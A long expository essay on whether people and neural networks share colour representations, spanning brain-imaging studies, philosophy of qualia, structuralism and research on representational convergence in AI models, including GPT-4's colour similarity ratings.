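Researchers could already tell from brain scans which colour a person was looking at, but only with a program trained on scans of the same person. Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, tested whether a program could do this when trained only on other people's responses to colour. They scanned 15 adults with normal colour vision who watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness.

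The main difficulty is that brains differ in shape and layout, so the same position in two scans need not hold tissue that does the same job. To find the correspondence, the researchers showed everyone a black-and-white checkerboard pattern that moved slowly across the field of view. They then fitted a shared response model, which has the general form

X_i ≈ W_i S.

X_i is a table of activity in person i's brain, with a row for each voxel (a small block of tissue) and a column for each moment. S is a pattern of responses over time shared by all the brains, and W_i describes how that pattern appears in person i's voxels. Once the model has learned W_i from the checkerboard, W_iᵀx translates any new pattern of activity x from that brain into the common space. Bannert and Bartels translated the responses to colours this way, trained a classifier on all but one person, and tested it on the person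 left out.

The moving checkerboard provided anchors, because the researchers knew that everyone was seeing it in the same place at the same moment. This is much like using 300 shared words to compare two collections of word vectors. The results show that a correspondence learned from black-and-white patterns carries over to colour, but they don't show that anyone could find the correspondence without anchors.

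Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing*, reports that the classifier identified the left-out person's colours significantly more often than chance, which is one in three for three colours. This shows that people's responses have something in common, but they may still differ a good deal. The test therefore doesn't support the conclusion in Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* that responses to colour "don't seem to vary much from person to person".

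Part of what people share seems to be a link between colour and location in the field of view. Each visual area of the brain contains a map of that field, and different parts of the map respond more strongly to different colours. Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* describes one area where tissue that handles the centre of the field responds more strongly to yellow and tissue that handles the edges responds more strongly to red. The pattern differs from one visual area to another but is consistent across people. Bannert and Bartels suspect that an unknown evolutionary pressure produced this arrangement, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*.

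The scans also average activity over millimetres of tissue containing many neurons, so two people could show the same pattern even if different neurons respond to red within each voxel. The experiment used only simple patterns and did not include blue, which the visual system processes differently. Bannert told Dolan that people's experiences of colour might differ drastically even if their brain activity is similar.

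The experiment shows that people's codes for colour are partly alike, but not that people need similar codes to understand each other. The codes could be alike just because human eyes and brains develop in similar ways. People who know about colours but have never had these visual responses provide a better test.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind girl who by about the age of five treated colour words as a separate group. She knew that physical objects have colours but ideas don't. She couldn't apply "green" to a new object by herself, and she knew that she had to ask a sighted person what colour it was.

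Blind people can also learn which colours are similar. Gloria Strauss Marmor reported in 1978 that people blind from early in life judged the similarity of named colours much as sighted people did, placing the hues roughly in a circle. Later research has found more variation among blind people than Marmor's results suggest. Since blind people cannot see that orange resembles red, they must have learned it from what others say or worked it out from other things they know.

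In 1992 Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper compared how similar people judged colours to be when they saw them and when they were given only the names. Red–green colour-blind people put red and green close together when they looked at the colours, but judged the names much more like people with typical vision did. So one person can have two relational structures for colour, one from seeing and one from language. An observer needs the structure from language to predict what a colour-blind person will say about "red" and "green", and the structure from seeing to predict which sock he will pick up.

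Blind and sighted people disagree about the colours of particular things. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2019 that blind and sighted adults agreed less about the colours of animals than about their size, shape or texture. This was surprising because colours are easy to put into words, so blind people might be expected to have heard most of them. In 2021 the same laboratory reported that blind people were less likely than sighted people to give the usual colour of natural things such as fruit, but understood colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two fruits of the same kind to share a colour, and two stop signs to share one because the colour has a purpose, but they didn't expect two cars to match. Both groups also reasoned this way about objects they had never heard of, so they weren't just repeating learned facts.

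People can also know an object's colour without using it to compare that object with others. In 2007, Andrew Connolly, Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill found that colour influenced how similar sighted people judged fruits and vegetables to be, but did not influence blind people's judgements, even when they knew the colours. A blind shopper and a sighted one may both know that lemons are yellow, but only the sighted shopper treats this as important when comparing lemons with other fruit, so the same fact has a different conceptual role for each of them.

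The brain activity differs too. In 2020 Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues scanned blind and sighted people while testing what they knew about the colours of objects. A region in the left anterior temporal lobe, on the side of the brain towards the front, supported this knowledge in both groups. Other regions, including some that respond when people see colour, did so only in the sighted. The researchers concluded that the brain stores knowledge of colour in at least two forms, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning. Sighted people have both forms. Even in the region that both groups use, individual neurons may encode this knowledge differently.

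These findings are strong evidence against the view that people must share visual codes to talk about colour. A blind person's understanding of colour still has limits, which depend on the task. She can explain why a traffic light needs different colours, infer that a green banana isn't ripe, and correct someone who says that orange is unlike red. But she can't fetch red paint from a shelf of unlabelled tins without an anchor, such as a phone that reads out colours or a friend who can see the tins. The phone would let her apply the word "red" correctly without giving her visual cortex the responses that sighted people have.

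### Could red look different to two people who agree?

Even if two people apply "red" to the same things and agree on which colours are similar, red might look different to them. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and the reverse. Each could use these appearances to tell flowers apart and could name them correctly, so neither would be mistaken. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum. In the modern version, retold in Allen's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, tomatoes look to one person the way fresh grass looks to another.

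In 1982 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that the supposed difference between Locke's two people makes sense even though they can never compare their experiences. He began with a change within one person. Suppose someone wakes up and finds that grass looks the way tomatoes did yesterday. He would notice the change and could tell others about it, so the idea of such a change makes sense. Suppose he then gets used to it, relearns his colour words and behaves as he did before, although tomatoes still look to him the way grass once did. He now behaves like someone whose experience never changed, but he experiences tomatoes differently from that person. If that is possible, two people who have always agreed about colours could also differ in this way.

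The most doubtful step is that the experience stays inverted while everything else adapts. Daniel Dennett argued in 1988 that a surgeon could make a patient report an inversion in two ways. She could swap signals early in the visual system, which would change his experiences, or she could leave his experiences alone and alter the memories and reactions he compares them with. In both cases he would say that grass looks the way tomatoes used to. Since he couldn't tell which operation he had undergone, his report does not establish that his experience changed. Dennett concluded that there are no private qualities of experience of the kind the story assumes. Someone who believes in such qualities can reply that the two operations would have different results even if the patient couldn't tell them apart.

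Shoemaker accepted inversion without giving up functionalism entirely. He thought we could explain the similarity of two experiences by its effects, such as which objects a person confuses or groups together, but could not explain in this way what makes an experience the particular one it is. On this view, a person's functional organisation includes relations such as "red looks more like orange than like green", but not the particular look of red. We could then study the relations as Kawakita and colleagues do, but not the look of red.

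### Inverted Earth and dancing qualia

In 1990 Ned Block described a case in which experience stays the same while the world changes. On Inverted Earth, everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are also swapped, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Suppose someone drugs you, puts colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, and moves you to Inverted Earth in place of your double. When you wake up, the lenses make the yellow sky look blue to you. You call it "blue", and everyone agrees.

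At first, your word "blue" still means blue, so you are wrong to call the yellow sky "blue". But after many years among speakers who use "blue" for yellow things, and with yellow things regularly causing you to say it, your word plausibly comes to mean yellow, as theirs does. Your experience stays the same throughout. Block concluded that what an experience is like cannot simply be a matter of what it represents.

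The philosopher Michael Tye, who thinks that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents, rejects this. He replied that the lenses stop your visual system from working as it should. He argues that your visual states represent what they track when the system works normally, so they still represent blue after you move. On his account, your experiences keep both their character and their content, even if your words change their meaning. The dispute is about which links to the world fix content, much as in the debate over Twin Earth. On either account, you and the inhabitants would agree about which things to call "blue" even if your inner states differed.

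David Chalmers argued in 1995 that experience cannot vary quite so freely. He asks us to suppose that a person and a silicon copy have the same functional organisation, down to individual neurons and chips, but that the person sees red where the copy sees blue. We could turn the person into the copy by replacing a few neurons at a time with chips. Somewhere along the way there must be two systems that differ in only a small part of their circuitry but have clearly different experiences.

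Chalmers then imagines installing both versions of that circuit in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth changes the person's experience from red to blue and back. But the two circuits affect the rest of the brain in exactly the same way, so the person never notices the change and goes on saying that the tomato looks the same. Chalmers calls these experiences "dancing qualia", qualia being the qualities of experience. He thinks it very implausible that someone who is paying attention and thinking clearly could miss such a change. He concludes that systems with the same fine-grained organisation almost certainly have the same experiences, although he doesn't consider the alternative contradictory.

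A critic could reply that the person would report no change even if their experience did change, because noticing would require a functional difference and Chalmers's thought experiment rules that out. On this view, the person's silence is no evidence that the experience stayed the same. The argument therefore depends on how implausible we find it that people could be so badly wrong about their own experience.

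| Thought experiment | What stays the same | What is supposed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted spectrum | Words, behaviour and similarity judgements | How colours look |
| Inverted Earth | How colours look, and inner states | The colours of things and what the words refer to |
| Dancing qualia | Fine-grained functional organisation | How colours look |

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument does not show that two ordinary people see red alike. It applies only to systems whose parts interact in exactly the same pattern, and no two human brains are that similar. Two people can agree on the colour of every tomato while their brains differ greatly in detailed organisation, so their experiences may differ too.

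### Are experiences defined by their relations?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that relations among experiences reveal more than these thought experiments suggest. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) calls this approach structuralism and reports the philosopher Holger Lyre's view that every experience depends on all the others. The strongest form of structuralism holds that an experience is nothing more than its place in the structure of relations, so red is whatever has red's relations to orange, green and the rest.

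Tsuchiya, one of the senior researchers on the 93-colour study, has proposed a mathematical basis for the approach. In 2021 he and the mathematician Hayato Saigo applied category theory, which describes objects by the arrows between them. They drew on a result called the Yoneda lemma, which implies that an object's arrows determine it completely, apart from differences that no arrow could reveal. More precisely, if A and B receive the same arrows from every object, in a way that also respects how arrows combine, then A and B are isomorphic, which means that they have the same structure:

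Hom(−, A) ≅ Hom(−, B) implies A ≅ B.

The corresponding result for distances is that two colours that look at all different must differ in their distance to at least one colour. To prove this, suppose that colours x and y are equally far from every colour z, so that d(z, x) = d(z, y). Taking z to be x gives d(x, y) = d(x, x) = 0, so x and y look the same.

This justifies describing a colour by its relations, but it doesn't give us a way to compare two people. The proof assumes that we know which colour each distance is measured to. If we know only the distances, we can't tell the twelve evenly spaced hues apart, because each has one hue at 0 steps, two at each distance from 1 to 5 steps, and one at 6. Within one person, red and green still differ because red is 0 steps from red and green is not, but this uses red to identify red. To apply the result across two people, we would need to know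 how far one person's red is from the other's, and nobody can compare the two experiences directly.

The same example is a problem for the strong form of structuralism. If an experience were nothing more than its place in an unlabelled structure, all twelve hues would be the same experience, since a symmetry can carry any of them to any other. But someone with such a colour circle would plainly see twelve different hues. A structuralist could answer that human colour space is too irregular to have such symmetries, as Xu and Kanan's results suggest for rotations. Structuralism would then work for us partly by luck. Alternatively, the structuralist could include relations between colours and other experiences. Kawakita and colleagues suggest adding comparisons across the senses, such as between colours and musical notes, on the principle that more relations identify an experience more precisely.

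Johannes Kleiner, who works on mathematical models of consciousness, has raised Newman's problem for structural theories of this kind. To avoid it, a theory has to specify which relations among experiences it is about, such as one colour looking more similar to a second than to a third. But looking similar is itself a feature of experience. So the theory describes how experiences are related but assumes that there is something it is like to notice the relation.

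Kawakita and colleagues make a weaker claim than strong structuralism. In *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, they distinguish two statements:

- If two people have the same experiences, their experiences have the same relations.
- If two people's experiences have the same relations, the experiences are the same.

The researchers assume that if two people have the same experiences, the relations between those experiences are also the same. Different relations therefore imply different experiences, which is why the researchers think colour-typical and colour-blind people experience colours differently. They say they are not claiming the reverse, so if the relations match, the experiences may or may not be the same.

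Allen, a philosopher, says the research infers identical experiences from matching structures, and he criticises that inference. The researchers disown it, but his objection still helps show how much a match can rule out. He thinks that if red looked different to one person, every other colour would too, and the relations could still be the same. A match is good evidence against an isolated difference, such as one person's red looking like another's brown while all their other colours agree, because that would change red's distances to the other colours. It is much weaker evidence against a difference that affects all the colours together.

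Even the necessary condition applies to the relations among experiences, which the researchers do not measure directly. They measure judgements, and they accept that these may also reflect what people know about colours. This effect can be large, since some blind people judge colour names much as sighted people do, although they have presumably never experienced colour. Agreement between two people's judgements is therefore not enough to show that they share the experience. Judgements of visible colours are better evidence than judgements of names, but a person who looks at red and orange patches may still be influenced by having learned that the two are similar.

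### Why the gap matters for moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. On many accounts, this depends at least partly on whether the being can feel anything, and above all on whether it can suffer. If two people see colours inverted relative to each other but agree about tomatoes and traffic lights, the inversion probably makes no moral difference. A difference in what they feel when they are hurt would matter much more.

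Suppose two patients rate their pain on a scale from 0 to 10. Both say that a burn is worse than a bruise and a bruise worse than a scratch, and both give the burn a 7. A nurse can understand their words, predict what will hurt them, and correct a child who calls a tickle "pain". But every pain could be twice as strong for one patient as for the other. The order of their pains and the ratios between them would still be the same, and so would their ratings if each patient took 10 to mean the worst pain he could imagine. The nurse could treat both patients well if she had enough painkiller. If she had only one dose, she would want to know who was in more pain, and she couldn't learn that from their words or from the relations among their pains.

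A more serious possibility is that one of two matching systems feels nothing. Language models can produce colour similarities that match those of people with typical vision, but Kawakita and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the models are conscious or experience colour as humans do. The same caution should apply to words for feelings. A system might apply "pain" to the right injuries, relate it correctly to fear and relief, accept corrections, and still feel no pain. Chalmers's argument wouldn't settle whether it does, because a system could use words as we do without having anything like the detailed organisation of a human brain.

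Failed communication doesn't show that experience isn't shared, either. A newborn baby cannot say that it is in pain, and an injured animal has no concept of pain that we could match word by word with ours. Infobae reports that people with alexithymia, who find it hard to express their emotions, can still distinguish subtle differences in what they feel in response to videos, even when they cannot put those feelings into words. Judging how much they feel by how well they talk about it would underestimate their feelings.

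## What do independently trained neural networks share?

Researchers can record every activation in two neural networks and compare them over thousands of inputs, which nobody can do with the neurons of two people who say "red". By 2024, many such comparisons suggested that large networks arrange their inputs in similar ways, even when one has learned only from pictures and the other only from text. Work from 2026 supports a narrower claim, that as networks improve, they increasingly match in which inputs they place close together, but much less in how close they place them.

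### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. According to the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and a network that learns enough from either will come to model the events themselves.

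They gave three reasons to expect this, all of which apply more strongly to larger and more general models. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network that must perform more tasks has fewer it can use. A bigger network is also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And training tends to find simple solutions, which should keep a big network from using its spare capacity on an unusual one.

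They also proved a result about an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. If the world is smooth enough, the dot product of two observations' vectors will then equal, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. For example, if tomatoes and basil each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 2%, they occur together twice as often as chance would predict (0.02 / 0.01), so their PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same one. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do. A network for pictures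 and a network for sentences would therefore learn the same table of dot products, apart from a constant, though one set of vectors might be a rotation of the other.

Real captions don't meet this condition, because "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree only on what both their inputs contain. In a preliminary test, they gave language models captions of different lengths for the same pictures, and the language models agreed more with vision models when the captions were more detailed.

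### Scoring the similarity of two networks

To compare two networks, researchers usually run the same items through both and calculate a similarity matrix for each. They then score how well the two matrices agree, and three measures are especially common.

- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** correlates the distances in one matrix with the corresponding distances in the other, often by rank.
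- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses dot products instead of distances. After subtracting the average vector in each network, it treats each table of dot products as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the two lists. If the tables are K and L, the score is Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).
- **Mutual nearest neighbours** finds each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks, calculates the share of them that are the same, and averages this over all items.

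All three assess a known pairing of items and can't be used to find one. They can also give quite different scores to the same pair of networks. Agents A and B from the three-colour example have codes that differ by a quarter turn, so they score 1 on all three. But suppose we compare A with the version of A whose second coordinate is three times as large.

| Measure | A and B | A and stretched A |
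|---|---|---|
| RSA (by rank) | 1 | 0.50 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.85 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | 1 | 0.67 |

Stretching moves orange away from green, so green's nearest neighbour changes from orange to red, while red and orange remain each other's nearest neighbours. The scores fall even though such stretching doesn't necessarily change a network's outputs, as in the earlier example.

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between models mainly by mutual nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another than weaker models did. They also compared language models with vision models, using captions and pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions agreed with a vision model's neighbours among the pictures. Language models that agreed more with vision models also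 did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic, but this doesn't mean that the agreement helped them, since larger models tend to have both higher agreement and better test scores.

The highest agreement between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, so an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Two unrelated networks would score about k / (n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, or roughly 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 items. The agreement was therefore far above chance but far from complete, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference. Two models of the same language can agree much more. When Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec by describing each word through its similarities to shared anchors, roughly half of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both.

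### Why bigger networks look more alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of units in a layer and therefore the number of entries in each vector. If the vectors are random and have many entries, each is nearly at a right angle to all the others. A table of their dot products then has large numbers on the diagonal, where each vector is multiplied by itself, and relatively small numbers everywhere else. Any two tables like this look alike, so CKA gives them a high score.

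For n random vectors with d entries each, the expected score is about d / (n + d). When n is 1,024, the score is about 0.16 for d = 192, 0.50 for d = 1,024 and 0.89 for d = 8,192. Activations in real networks are less evenly spread than random noise, so the inflation is usually smaller. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on d.

Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Suppose each comparison independently has a 1% chance of giving a misleadingly high score. Two networks with 2 layers each allow 4 comparisons, so the chance of at least one such score is about 4%. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, which raises the chance to about 76%. The real effect is weaker because neighbouring layers resemble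 each other, so the comparisons aren't independent, but it still grows with depth.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the pairs. They keep one network's items in order and reorder the other's at random, so that a picture of a dog might end up with a caption about a bridge. Any similarity that remains can't come from the network's treating the same items alike. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, record the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeat this many times. If c is a value that only about 5% of these scores exceed, and s is the score for the true pairs, the corrected score is

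max[(s − c) / (1 − c), 0].

For example, if c is 0.50, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 and anything below 0.50 becomes 0, while a perfect score remains 1.

They then repeated the comparison of language and vision models using 204 model pairs and 1,024 captioned pictures. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability rank. The table includes Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation.

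| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the apparent convergence in the first two measures therefore came from the networks' size. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 suggest that this trend is much weaker than it had seemed, but still present. The trend in nearest neighbours barely changed.

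Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to items that are close together. It showed no alignment after the correction, so the models seem to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. The general pattern was the same when they compared language models with video models. The overlap in neighbours increased with the language model's capability, but only for the larger video models.

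Gröger and colleagues call their narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. The Platonic hypothesis implies it, because networks with the same distances also have the same neighbours, but the converse is false. The narrower claim is also weaker than the idealised proof suggests, since in that proof the networks agree on the whole table of dot products. Captions that leave out much of what is in a picture might explain part of the shortfall, though Gröger and colleagues consider the cause an open question.

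### Relations and distances at two scales

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours considers only nearby items and ignores their exact distances, while CKA considers all items and depends on the exact numbers. Either difference could explain the contrast between their results. Separating the two explanations requires a measure that considers all items but ignores exact distances.

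The comparison uses a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. To build one, we link the closest pair of items, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that the existing links already connect. A tree of n items always has n − 1 links, and the score for two networks is the share of those links that appear in both trees. In the three-colour example, A's tree links red with orange and orange with green, while the stretched version's tree links red with orange and red with green. One of the two links appears in both trees, so the score is 0.5.

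For both this measure and mutual nearest neighbours, You and colleagues then added a requirement that distances agree. Each shared link counts for

w = exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ),

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. The number τ sets how strict the requirement is. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

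They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures and corrected all scores by shuffling. The table gives the average corrected score as a percentage of its value when distances were ignored.

| Requirement on distances | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Loose (τ = 1) | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Moderate (τ = 0.1) | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Strict (τ = 0.01) | 5.8% | 5.5% |

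Some decline was inevitable, because a stricter requirement penalises the same mismatch more heavily. The stronger evidence is that, at both scales, agreement also rose less with model capacity as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues found the same pattern using video models and a different distance measure. However, if we ignore the correction for chance, the scores at τ = 1 would fit differences of only very roughly 15–20% in the lengths of shared links. A task that depends only on which things resemble each other could tolerate such differences.

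The evidence about scale is less clear. When distances didn't count, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than expected by chance on both measures, and the pairs that agreed most on neighbours also agreed most on spanning trees, with a rank correlation of 0.968. But part of this correlation is built into the measures. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. The tree also contains some longer links that hold the set together, but it leaves out most relations between distant items. You et al. acknowledge that other kinds of global structure may behave differently.

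*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question from pictures and text to networks that learn to predict what will happen in an environment. It reports evidence that these networks also converge, within limits that depend on their architecture.

### Does agreement show what reality is like?

Two networks could agree with each other and both be wrong, just as two people can share a mistaken belief. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, therefore separate five claims that the Platonic hypothesis tends to run together:

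- Vectors learned from different languages and media have a structure in common.
- This common structure is growing.
- It represents the world accurately.
- It is becoming more accurate.
- It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

They defend the first claim, reject the last as unjustified, and take no position on the other three. Similarity scores are direct evidence about only the first two, because calculating them doesn't involve comparing either network with the world.

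Ramidi and Scharp use dragons to argue that shared structure need not represent anything real. The English word "dragon" has a vector near those for "serpent" and "monster", its Portuguese counterpart has a similar position among Portuguese words, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, even though dragons don't exist. They also recall an experiment in which someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both into the same water, which feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. We may therefore learn more about people than about water from a shared concept of "hot".

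Their last argument uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". In their version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "Grue" seems artificial because we define it in terms of green, blue and a date, but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define "green" in the same roundabout way. For all we know, our ordinary concepts are equally roundabout when described in fundamental terms, and finding that several networks use them wouldn't show otherwise.

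These arguments work well against the claim about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues may not need it. They say that an "event" in their proof can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. A story about a dragon could be such an event. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a similarly modest reading, in which models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. It also warns that without a criterion for what fixes a representation's content, we may mistake spurious correlations for genuine representation.

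Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is that people produce both the texts and the pictures. Mountains and trails occur together in people's experience, so someone describing a hike is likely to mention both, and photographs of hikes show both. The networks would then share the patterns in how humans experience the world. Part of the similarity may also arise because many embedding models use similar mathematics. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and tend to choose designs that suit the available hardware.

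If this explanation is right, networks trained on human data will tend to group things as people do, which makes it easier for people and networks to understand each other. We have less reason to expect the same groupings from a network trained only on, say, the vibrations of factory machines.

### Using one network's decoder with another's encoder

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's vectors, which similarity scores don't measure. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. As Huh and colleagues recount, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi did this in 2015 with image classifiers, training a small extra layer to translate between the two halves. They joined a network trained on pictures of objects to one trained on pictures of places, and the combination still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

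The extra layer learns from examples, however, so the two halves didn't have to be compatible to begin with. Moschella and colleagues did without it by using the same anchor-based descriptions as in their comparison of word vectors, which they call relative representations. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a set of anchor items whose counterparts are known for both networks, such as the same sentences in English and Spanish.
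2. Run the anchors and all other items through each network's encoder, the part that turns inputs into vectors.
3. Replace each item's vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors, always in the same order.
4. Train a decoder, the part that turns vectors into an output, on the lists from the first encoder.
5. Connect this decoder to the second encoder, without any further training.

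If e(x) is an item's original vector and a₁ to a_m are the anchors, the new description is

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_m))).

Suppose agents A and B use red and orange as anchors. A's code for green is (−1, 0), which has a cosine of −1 with A's red and −0.8 with A's orange. B's code for green is (0, −1), but its cosines with B's red and orange are the same. A decoder trained on A to output "green" for the list of cosines (−1, −0.8) will therefore output it for B too. The two encoders' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions, because the list always has one entry per anchor.

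This works exactly if the two encoders' vectors differ only by rotation, reflection or uniform scaling, which leave angles unchanged. Stretching one set of vectors unevenly changes the angles, so the method is no longer exact. In the stretched version of A, orange's cosine with red falls from 0.8 to 0.41. Moschella and colleagues assume that separate training runs approximately preserve angles, and their experiments show how far this is true.

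In the simplest experiment, networks learned to compress small images and then reconstruct them. Moschella and colleagues swapped encoders and decoders between networks that differed only in their random starting points. Swapping raised the average error from 1.58 to 100.56 with ordinary vectors, but only from 2.78 to 8.16 with relative representations. Relative representations made swapping workable, though they reconstructed the images slightly less well when nothing was swapped.

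In a harder test, a classifier learned to tell good ratings from bad ones using English Amazon reviews. It then had to classify reviews in other languages, each with its own encoder. The anchors were either translated reviews or Wikipedia sentences that appear in both languages. The results are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100.

| Language of the reviews | Ordinary vectors | Relative, with translated reviews | Relative, with Wikipedia sentences |
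|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

With ordinary vectors, the classifier did about as well as guessing when the language changed. With relative representations, a classifier trained only on English did well on Spanish but much worse on Japanese. The anchors didn't need to come from the same subject area, since Wikipedia sentences worked nearly as well as reviews, and slightly better for Japanese.

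Swapping also affected fine distinctions more than broad ones. Moschella and colleagues trained a decoder with one image encoder and connected it to another of a different design. When the task was to sort pictures into 20 broad categories, the score fell from 91.9 to 76.8. With 1,000 narrower categories, it fell from 78.9 to 30.8. The two tasks used different pictures, so the number of categories may not be the only reason for the larger drop. Still, we would expect this result if the two encoders represented the same pictures as roughly alike but differed in the exact angles between them.

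In 2023, Antonio Pio Ricciardi and colleagues extended this kind of stitching to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error (*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). An agent that navigates by camera has an encoder that turns images into vectors and a policy that turns those vectors into movements. With relative representations, one agent's encoder could in principle supply the input to another agent's policy. An agent that had learned to recognise roads in snow could then use the steering of one that had learned to drive in summer. This is a stricter test than classifying reviews, because each movement changes what the agent sees next, so small errors can accumulate.

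### GPT-4's judgements of colour

Colour is a simple test of what a network can learn from text alone. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in pictures, and separately by their vectors from language models. Both arrangements roughly resembled the way people perceive colours, though perhaps not closely enough to match individual colours.

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, the paper that compared people's judgements of 93 colours, reports a test of this with GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The researchers gave GPT-4 each pair of colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use (FF0000 is pure red), and had it rate how different the two colours were on a scale from 0 to 7. They averaged five ratings for each pair. They did the same with the older GPT-3.5 and also calculated distances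 between the colours in two standard colour models, RGB and LAB. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, while LAB is designed to approximate human perception.

They then compared the results with people's ratings, both by correlation and by Gromov-Wasserstein matching.

| Comparison | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Typical vision and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
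| Typical vision and LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Typical vision and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Typical vision and RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind and GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1.08% |

The method correctly matched 85 of the 93 colours when it compared GPT-4's ratings with those of people with typical vision. When it compared GPT-4's ratings with those of colour-blind people, it matched only one, which is what random guessing would achieve, despite a correlation of 0.67. Matching colour-blind people with people with typical vision had failed in much the same way. Someone who looked only at the correlations might have concluded that GPT-4 was barely more humanlike than LAB.

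The matching rate again counts near misses as errors. GPT-3.5 matched few colours exactly, but it usually matched the others to similar colours. The errors with LAB didn't follow this pattern.

The results also don't show that GPT-4 resembles people more than people resemble each other. Two groups with typical vision matched on only 51% of colours in the researchers' other study, but those groups were much smaller. Here, the researchers averaged the ratings of all 426 people with typical vision, which gave a much less noisy similarity matrix.

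GPT-4 probably learned about colour mostly from English text, and the participants came from an English-speaking region, so the match might be weaker for other languages. A version of GPT-4 that received the colours as images instead of codes gave similar results, with a slightly lower matching rate.

The study compared only GPT-4's answers with people's. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's internal vectors in January 2024, so they couldn't check whether colours have the same structure inside the model. GPT-4 might have produced humanlike ratings from facts about colours it had learned from text, much as some blind people judge that orange is closer to red than to blue.

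## When do different internals lead to different behaviour?

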